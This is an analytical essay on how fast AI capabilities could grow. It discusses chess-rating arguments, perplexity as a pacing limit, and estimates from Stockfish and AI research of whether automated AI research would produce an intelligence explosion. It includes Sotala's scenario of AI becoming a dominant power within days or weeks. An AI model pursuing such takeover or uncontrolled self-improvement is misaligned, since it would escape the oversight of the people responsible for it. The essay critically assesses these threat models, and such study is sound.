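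Mathematics has no counterpart to perfect play, because there are infinitely many problems and no known limit to how difficult they can be. Some statements cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms, but this does not limit how skilled one can become at solving the rest.

Language models went from unreliable arithmetic to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about six years, while chess programs took 49 to go from beginner to champion. The comparison favors mathematics, since the language models of 2020 could draw on decades of AI research, and people still contributed to the proof in 2026. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Even so, six years is far shorter than any of the crossing times for board games.

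A computer can easily check whether a proof is correct, but it can't certify that a result is important or that a new theory is worth developing. Nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines. A shorter version, posted five days later, has 76,000 lines, which gives mathematicians a much better chance of understanding it.

#### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. For each question, the bots' score is

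score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones that the teams gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. This means that they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. In the summer of 2026 the average was −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of one percent.

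| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were still better. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots had shown no clear improvement for a year before they closed most of the gap. This record covers only the top of the human range because it doesn't compare the bots with beginners.

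Other comparisons point the same way, with some dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the result of the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the markets do. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by 2026.

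Profit is an imperfect test of forecasting skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one company describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Alexander believes such reports but acknowledges that luck could explain an individual result. Many people are trying, and the luckiest are also the most likely to talk about it.

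Luck matters because forecasting has a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can remove. One common measure is the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and constant guesses of 50% score 0.5. If an event has a true probability p, even a forecaster who knows p has an average score of

2 × p × (1 − p)

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance should expect a Brier score of 0.42. Sotala reports that superforecasters averaged 0.07 in the second year of a large contest, which is what such a forecaster should expect on questions where they are about 96% sure. We can't tell how much lower the score could have gone, because nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event.

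The small gap between bots and professionals therefore has two possible explanations. The bots may still be improving and have only just reached the professionals' level, in which case they should soon pull ahead. Or both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information, in which case even a much more capable AI would gain only a small lead. Two seasons with a gap near zero are too few to tell which is right. Better information can also raise the limit, as the development of meteorology did for weather forecasts.

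#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

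Checking this work takes a lot of human time because a person has to compare each result with the professional's. The training signal is also weaker than in Go, since clients can disagree about what makes a good design or video.

A pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look sudden. If an agent's work is just below professional quality on many projects, a small gain may bring them all up to standard at once. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes another reason for steep gains. Complex work consists of tasks within tasks, so improvements multiply. A programmer who plans half as many steps and completes each in half the time finishes in a quarter of the time.

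The index also can't measure how far AI exceeds people. An agent that barely matches the professional on every project scores 100%, and so does one that is ten times better. The score a typical professional would get is uncertain too, and might be well below 100%, because two equally skilled freelancers would probably not match each other on every project. AI had not clearly crossed the human range by November 2026, but with a score of 41.3% it may be closer to doing so than it appears.

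AI has advanced furthest relative to people in mathematics, where work is easiest to check, and least in freelance work, where checking depends on human judgment. This fits the idea that feedback matters more than a task's complexity. *Intermediate Superintelligence* proposed instead that computers' advantage shrinks as problems become more open-ended and complex, citing software and novels as areas where they still lagged badly. The Riemann proof is evidence against such a general rule. But three cases are too few to decide between these explanations, particularly as AI companies have invested heavily in mathematics and many freelance projects also require skill with images, sound or specialized software.

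### What human expertise suggests about AI

Sotala also puts feedback at the center of an argument about how capable AI could become and how quickly. It draws on research into human experts and has four main steps:

1. Experts perform well because they have learned patterns that tell them what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next.
2. People learn such patterns only in fields that are predictable enough and give good feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters become experts, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often do little better than novices.
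3. An AI could learn more patterns than a person and combine more of them at once. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps.
4. Much of the feedback already exists in records, so an AI would not always have to wait for the world to respond.

Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that they do not cap AI near human ability, and that AI could still plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks.

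Evidence from superforecasters supports the third step. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead, and they outperformed intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They probably did not consider vastly more factors than others, so modest improvements in method may bring large gains. Sotala also cites a long-term study of exceptionally talented children, in which 19% of those in the top 0.01% later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1%. Greater ability still seemed to help at the top of the human range, though family background and opportunities could explain some of the difference.

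In the fourth step, Sotala replied to the objection that knowledge requires interaction with the world. Sotala pointed out that chess players improve by studying old games and predicting the next move, and suggested that an AI could learn about people in the same way from the internet. Language models have since learned largely in this way. Sotala also thought that combining proof-checking software with learned intuition might eventually produce superhuman mathematical ability, which is roughly what happened ten years later.

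The claim about days or weeks has much less support. Sotala found no reason why a takeoff must take longer than that, but that does not show that such a fast takeoff is likely. Forecasting bots took about two years from Metaculus's first comparison to match professionals, and even that was unusually fast. Records also contain little about failed experiments, private negotiations or untried actions, and Sotala accepts that fields such as physics would probably need new experiments. An AI could begin with mathematics and software, where it would not have to wait, but Sotala's argument does not establish how much power over the world those skills would give it.

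### When skill is not the limiting factor

A project can move slowly even when the people working on it are brilliant. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the examples of a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane, and a customer support agent, who can't finish a conversation before the customer does. Scientists wait for cells to grow, patients to recover or equipment to arrive.

A simple formula shows how much such delays matter. If skilled work takes up a share w of a project's time, and AI does that part k times faster while the delays stay the same, then

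speedup of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − w) + w / k)

If half of a project's time is skilled work and the rest is delays that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast AI only doubles the project's speed. The limit rises to a factor of ten if skilled work takes up 90% of the time. Chess has almost no such delays, since a program can start the next training game as soon as it finishes the last.

The formula assumes that the AI goes through the same steps people did, which may be wrong. A more skilled researcher might learn as much from one experiment as others do from ten, or see from existing data that an experiment is unnecessary. *Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves this open for AI research, where computing power is also a constraint. Superhuman AI might be three times as productive as people if progress comes from many small steps that each need new data, but it could be a thousand times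 as productive if people keep missing large opportunities in data they already have.

Programming offers some evidence that skill is not the only limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people spent the time saved on reviewing the extra code. This delay may be temporary, since companies could let AI do more of the reviewing once they trust it. Attacks like those on KataGo are a reason for caution, because an AI reviewer might share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Physical delays are harder to remove. Even a superhuman AI would have to wait five years for the full results of a clinical trial that follows patients for that long.

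## Whether steady rating gains imply slow self-improvement

Ed Felten's 2018 argument from the chess record against an AI takeoff doesn't depend on his estimate of a ceiling at perfect play. It would still apply if engines could go on improving forever. As he set it out for Princeton CITP, it has five steps:

1. The inputs to computer chess grew exponentially. Computing power doubled about every 18 months, and algorithms improved at a similar pace.
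2. The output, Elo rating, rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years.
3. Elo is the natural measure of chess skill, so skill itself grew only steadily.
4. Designing machines may be like chess. Exponential gains in a designer's intelligence may bring only steady gains in what it designs.
5. In that case machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line, without an explosion.

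Felten offered the fourth step as a possibility, one he found "very plausible" based on complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He also noted that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades while human health and happiness improved far more slowly. He concluded that people who expect an explosion must explain why machine design would escape such diminishing returns.

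### Three rules for a machine that designs its successor

Let I be the intelligence of the best machine. Felten's assumption is that the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k × log I

A logarithm changes so slowly that the rate is almost constant, so after a long time T, I is very roughly proportional to T. The rate is then about log T, which adds up to about T × log T over T years.

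Two philosophers have made stronger assumptions, both of which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The rate is then k × I, and growth is exponential. Nick Bostrom described a case in which a smarter machine also finds each further step easier. The rate is then k × I², which gives

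I = I₀ / (1 − k × I₀ × T)

where I₀ is the starting level. This becomes infinite when T reaches 1 / (k × I₀).

In the table, *I* starts at 10 and at first rises by one unit a year under all three rules. Logarithms are base 10.

| Years | Rate proportional to log I | Rate proportional to I | Rate proportional to I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 100 |
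| 10 | 21.8 | 27.2 | infinite |
| 20 | 36 | 74 | – |
| 50 | 90 | 1,484 | – |
| 100 | 197 | about 220,000 | – |

For year 100, T × log T gives 200, close to the 197 in the table. The first two rules are hard to tell apart after five years, and even the third is only slightly ahead. Early data on self-improving AI might therefore not show which rule the improvement follows.

Felten thought the last column was unrealistic. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human output had done so over the long run. World population once grew by 0.001% a year and later by 1%, cutting its doubling time from about 70,000 years to 70.

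Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from population growth. A model published in 1960 extended the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Christiano had also said that acceleration must end, but he asked whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity.

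### Elo or its exponential

The straight line in Felten's second step depends on the choice of scale. Give each player a strength

S = 10^(Elo/400)

and the expected score of player A against player B becomes S_A / (S_A + S_B). The predictions are exactly the same as before. Felten, who discusses this scale in a later post for Princeton CITP, calls it ExpElo. On this scale, the average gain of 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006 becomes growth of 28% a year. Chess programs ended up about 180,000 times as strong, so the same record is exponential.

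Felten accepted that the two scales are mathematically equivalent, but argued that Elo is more natural. He noted that Arpad Elo proposed it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and that the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This is weak support, because those classes are just as regular on the other scale, where the top of each class is 3.2 times as strong as the bottom. Chess officials needed a convenient way to sort players, and either scale would have worked.

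A reader, Sami Liedes, made the more basic objection that we have only an ordering of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess".

He may have conceded too much, because ratings also predict odds. If A beats B three times for each loss, and B beats C twice for each loss, the model predicts that A will beat C six times for each loss, which a ranking alone could not predict. ExpElo also has a true zero, a player who never scores, and doubling a player's ExpElo doubles their odds of beating any opponent. So within any one game, such as chess, it is a ratio scale, like length or weight. But a player with ten times the odds of winning need not understand chess ten times as well, since a player who makes slightly fewer mistakes may win nearly every decisive game.

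Felten thought other tasks had clearer measures, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considers an AI whose error rate e falls exponentially. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, then

average value per answer = R − e × (R − W)

In Felten's model, people keep doing a task until the AI's error rate falls below theirs, so the AI adds nothing before then. Suppose its error rate halves every year. One year after overtaking people, it has delivered half of all the benefit it can ever bring, and after three years seven eighths. Felten took this flattening as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But smooth progress can have abrupt effects in this model, and a reader replied that a sudden step from less useful than people to nearly perfect, in enough fields, might permanently change human life.

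The date on which a program first beats the world champion, or an AI first does a researcher's job, doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Claims about takeoff are therefore safer when they refer to dates and tasks rather than the shape of a curve.

### Why general ability has no rating

Winning odds are much less informative about work that isn't a contest. Another reader of Felten's post imagined two students who score 50% and 75% on a mathematics test. The second student's score is 50% higher, but her odds of a right answer are three times as high, at three to one rather than one to one. Neither figure measures how much more mathematics she knows. Similarly, an AI that wins 999 of every 1,000 programming contests against another doesn't necessarily do a thousand times as much useful work.

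The usual measures of AI have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. But the size of a point depends on which tests people have written and on the formula that converts the results into an estimate of ability. Many newer tests require the long chains of reasoning that newer models are trained to produce, so some of the acceleration could come from the tests.

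METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, it added only 1.3 doublings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm because it makes progress look roughly linear. Choosing between these scales is like choosing between Elo and ExpElo.

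Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly between their fixed points. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that does not depend on any particular liquid, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

### The proposal to track AI by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that avoids tests altogether. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text or code that they have not seen. The measure is

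log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to what came next)

A lower pretraining loss is better. Researchers use this name because the loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which the model only learns to predict. Pachocki hoped that developers would use it to set shared limits, and would pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits of this kind.

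According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. No one could infer from those percentages that the last step included major mathematical discoveries. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

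The measure also changed pace abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Applying Felten's reasoning to the slow early trend would therefore have badly underestimated what the models were learning to do. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the acceleration may be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

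Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as programming and solving science problems. A commentary on the reply, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists these figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own capability index:

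| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equal in loss but 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, so loss does not rank the models correctly by capability. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that if labs capped loss, they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

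Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress such a cap would not stop. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

Perplexity can also mislead about how well a model predicts, because it heavily penalizes confident errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always have the better perplexity. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% sure has a loss of 0.69, while one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% sure has a better loss of 0.50.

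Comparisons between companies are even harder. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that OpenAI and Anthropic test on different data in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, as with ratings from two separate pools of chess players.

### What feeds back is research

Even with a better scale, Felten's argument would still depend on its fourth step, the analogy between playing chess and designing machines. To predict recursive improvement, forecasters need to know how much research progress each gain in AI ability brings. Chess ratings do not measure this, because an engine rated 3600 is no better at writing chess engines than one rated 1200.

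Felten also counted better algorithms as an input to chess, but for recursive improvement they are the output that matters. Stockfish's efficiency doubled about every 19 months between 2013 and 2021. By that measure, the results of chess research grew exponentially, while the growth in ratings was closer to linear. This doesn't show that the research could have sustained itself, because its pace also depended on how much work people put in.

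An example shows how much depends on the missing quantity. Suppose an AI's ability is rising by 50 points a year on an Elo-like scale when the AI takes over its own development, and that every 100 points doubles its research speed.

- If further points take no more research than before, ability becomes infinite in just under three years.
- If every 100 points also doubles the research needed for the next point, the two effects cancel, and ability keeps rising by 50 points a year.
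- If every 100 points quadruples the research needed, ability rises by only about 216 points in the first ten years.

A past rise of 50 points a year is compatible with all three cases, because the programs' higher ratings did not make their developers faster at research.

Some developers have begun to measure the feedback more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. This is closer to what forecasters need, but AI could do most of the work without speeding it up much if progress still had to wait for people or experiments. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to estimate the actual speedup. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

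### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies were putting 18 times as much research into it by the end. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves. Even a small decline in productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

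Thorstad also relies on much the same evidence as Felten. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, and Thorstad invites defenders of an explosion to name measures that grew exponentially instead. ExpElo and METR's time horizon are two such measures. But a change of scale can turn linear growth into exponential growth or the reverse, so whether defenders can name such a measure settles little.

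Thorstad's better point is that any measure of intelligence has to come with an explanation of what it means and why intelligence in that sense would make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and someone who says that computers became 33 million times more intelligent would have to explain both. Thorstad finds the existing explanations weak. Chalmers's main evidence is that Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would not have. That is a single case from the start of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. Bostrom assumed that computers had kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, which the 18-fold increase in effort contradicts.

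The strongest reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman already include this in their models of explosive growth. If AI does the research, each advance can also increase the amount of research done, so research and difficulty compound over the same rounds. The outcome depends on which grows faster. Economists often express this balance as a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

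Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how self-improvement could accelerate. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research needed to maintain that pace doubled only about four times. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice the computing power had produced twice the research, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and progress would have sped up.

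Nobody knows whether research would scale with computing power in that way. Chip research also requires factories that cost billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. A single such bottleneck could slow the whole loop, no matter how quickly the AI generated ideas. Software research doesn't require factories, but it still requires computing power to test ideas.

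## What research on chess engines suggests about recursive improvement

Stockfish's developers have kept an unusually full public record of their research since 2013, including how many changes they tested and how much stronger the engine became. This record is more relevant to machine design than the ratings Felten used, because it documents people trying to improve software. It can be used to estimate r.

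### How research effort becomes efficiency

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the efficiency of some software, or how much it achieves with a given amount of compute, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

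The constant θ sets the overall pace. β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 0.5, the efficiency of software that is four times as efficient grows half as fast for the same effort. λ describes how well people can do the research in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5 because people duplicate each other's work.

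The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If r is 2 and effort grows by 5% a year, efficiency grows by about 10% a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, so E = c × A for some constant c, and the equation becomes

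growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AIs that each write one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months, after which the same computers can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the two AIs take three months to write the next six, and four AIs then take four and a half months to write 18. If the number grows by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Ideas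 get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, compared with the first | Time for endless doublings, in first doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14 times as long | no limit |
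| 0.83 | 15% longer | 3.6 times as long | no limit |
| 1 | the same | the same | no limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about a third | about 9 |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | about a sixth | about 5.6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | less than a twentieth | about 3.4 |

No real program could double endlessly, so the last column gives a date by which the equation must have stopped working.

### The Stockfish estimate

Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to Stockfish. Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers, tests each patch by playing games with and without it. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. To measure efficiency, they took 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength between 2013 and 2024 and converted the Elo gains into equivalent compute, counting every 99 points as one doubling of compute.

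The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by that of the number of tests (23%), which gives about 2.4, far above the threshold. But this estimate can be badly wrong when growth has not settled into a steady pattern. If volunteers had run the same number of tests every day, the engine would still have improved, and the division would have given an infinite r.

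Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the equation itself by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed history most probable. Their version lets progress vary at random and allows occasional large jumps, because Stockfish improved suddenly when it adopted a neural network in 2020. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how uncertain the results were.

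| Quantity | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (ideas get harder to find) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (returns to parallel effort) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r, usually rounded to 0.83, is a little over one standard error below the threshold of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above the threshold.

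The low value of λ implies that running twice as many tests made progress only about 31% faster. If AI took over the research with these values of λ and β, each doubling would take 6% longer than the last, compared with 15% if λ were 1. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply.

The data give some evidence that testing drove progress. If testing had no effect, there would be only a 0.4% chance that including it in the model would improve the fit this much. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same check to the US economy, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. But some of the correlation in chess could come from progress increasing testing, since volunteers may lend more computers when the engine is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues had no good way to correct for this.

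The result also depends on the conversion from Elo to compute, because r is proportional to the number of doublings credited to Stockfish. At 99 points per doubling, the 631-point gap between versions 3 and 13 equals 6.4 doublings, but a direct match between them gave only five. Using five doublings lowers r to about 0.65, while using the older version's rate of 63 points per doubling raises it to about 1.3. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the standard error of 0.15. The estimate from the match is more reliable, though it covers only one pair of versions.

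### Estimates for other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. They had much less data for these, because the only measure of progress in each field was its average rate over a period of years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r and used that single rate of progress to narrow it.

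| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | about 19 months | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The four central estimates are all above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. SAT solvers search for a way to make a long logical formula true, a task that has little in common with training a language model.

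Epoch AI's summary of its work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the most weight to chess because the chess data are by far the best. They also measure a more relevant kind of efficiency. The Stockfish figures track how efficiently the software runs, and the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run depends on this kind of efficiency. The vision figures track the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures track the amount of practice. Epoch AI concludes that the chess estimate is "weak evidence" against an explosion if AI research is anything like engine research, but it still considers an r above 1 very plausible for software in general.

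### How far engine research resembles AI research

The study measures research effort by the number of patch tests, and each test needs both an idea and computer time. If AI took over the research, it could supply far more ideas, but computer time would stay fixed. Even with a million AI programmers on the Stockfish project, Fishtest could not run many more games than it does now. The programmers could choose better patches or use shorter games, but measured effort would not rise in proportion to their number. An r above 1 on this measure would therefore not guarantee that progress would accelerate with fixed compute.

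The test count also leaves out work done elsewhere. Stockfish's network was trained on positions that Leela Chess Zero had evaluated, and people working on other projects developed the methods behind both. Some of the progress credited to Fishtest may have come from that work.

The estimate could also be biased in the opposite direction, because top engines are close to perfect play. They draw so often that a large gain in efficiency may add few Elo points. Between versions 14 and 17, for example, Stockfish became about six times as efficient by its developers' account, but its 75-point gain on the Computer Chess Index would count as less than one doubling under the study's conversion. Progress would then seem to have slowed more than it had, making r too low. The Stockfish team's official tests reduce this problem because they later switched to unbalanced openings. To the extent that r is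 low because chess is running out of room for improvement, it is weak evidence about AI research, which has no known ceiling nearby.

Faster computers may have helped too. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving, even with the same number of researchers. The history of chess engines can't confirm or rule this out, because volunteers' computers also got faster between 2013 and 2024.

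### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on evidence from AI itself. They begin with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and argue that it leaves out two kinds of progress. After a model's main training, developers can improve it with further training, better prompts and software tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, which might double r again. They arrive at a range of about 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware was improving throughout the period the estimates cover but would stay fixed in their scenario.

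The final range includes the threshold, and it depends more on these adjustments than on the choice of field. The two upward adjustments would raise even the chess estimate to 3.3. Neither adjustment is based on measuring how much extra research a more capable AI can do.

Eth and Davidson argue that progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. They estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. Full automation would add so many researchers that the first doubling might take only a month or two. Suppose it took one month and r were 0.83, as in chess. Each later doubling would take longer, but seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, would still fit into about 11 months. If the chess estimate carried over to AI, it would count against endless acceleration but not against a year of very fast progress.

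More recent estimates of r are higher. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the chess study, and Parker Whitfill examined three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). For two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1. From the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared.

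That calculation is sensitive to λ. Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most models of research rule this out because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years if λ were 1, and about four and a half years if it were 0.39, the value estimated for Stockfish.

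Chan and colleagues also give reasons to distrust r itself. The estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. The number of published authors is a poor measure of effort. Economists developed the equation for growth of a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it at the growth rates it predicts for an explosion. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

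### Whether compute would hold the research back

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute. They describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, companies use σ percent more compute per worker. The condition for an explosion on fixed compute depends on σ:

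- If σ is above 1, thinking can replace compute fairly easily, and the condition is still that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share in research must exceed 1. If that share is one half, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on useful research effort. An explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could cause one.

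To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking and compute seem to be good substitutes.

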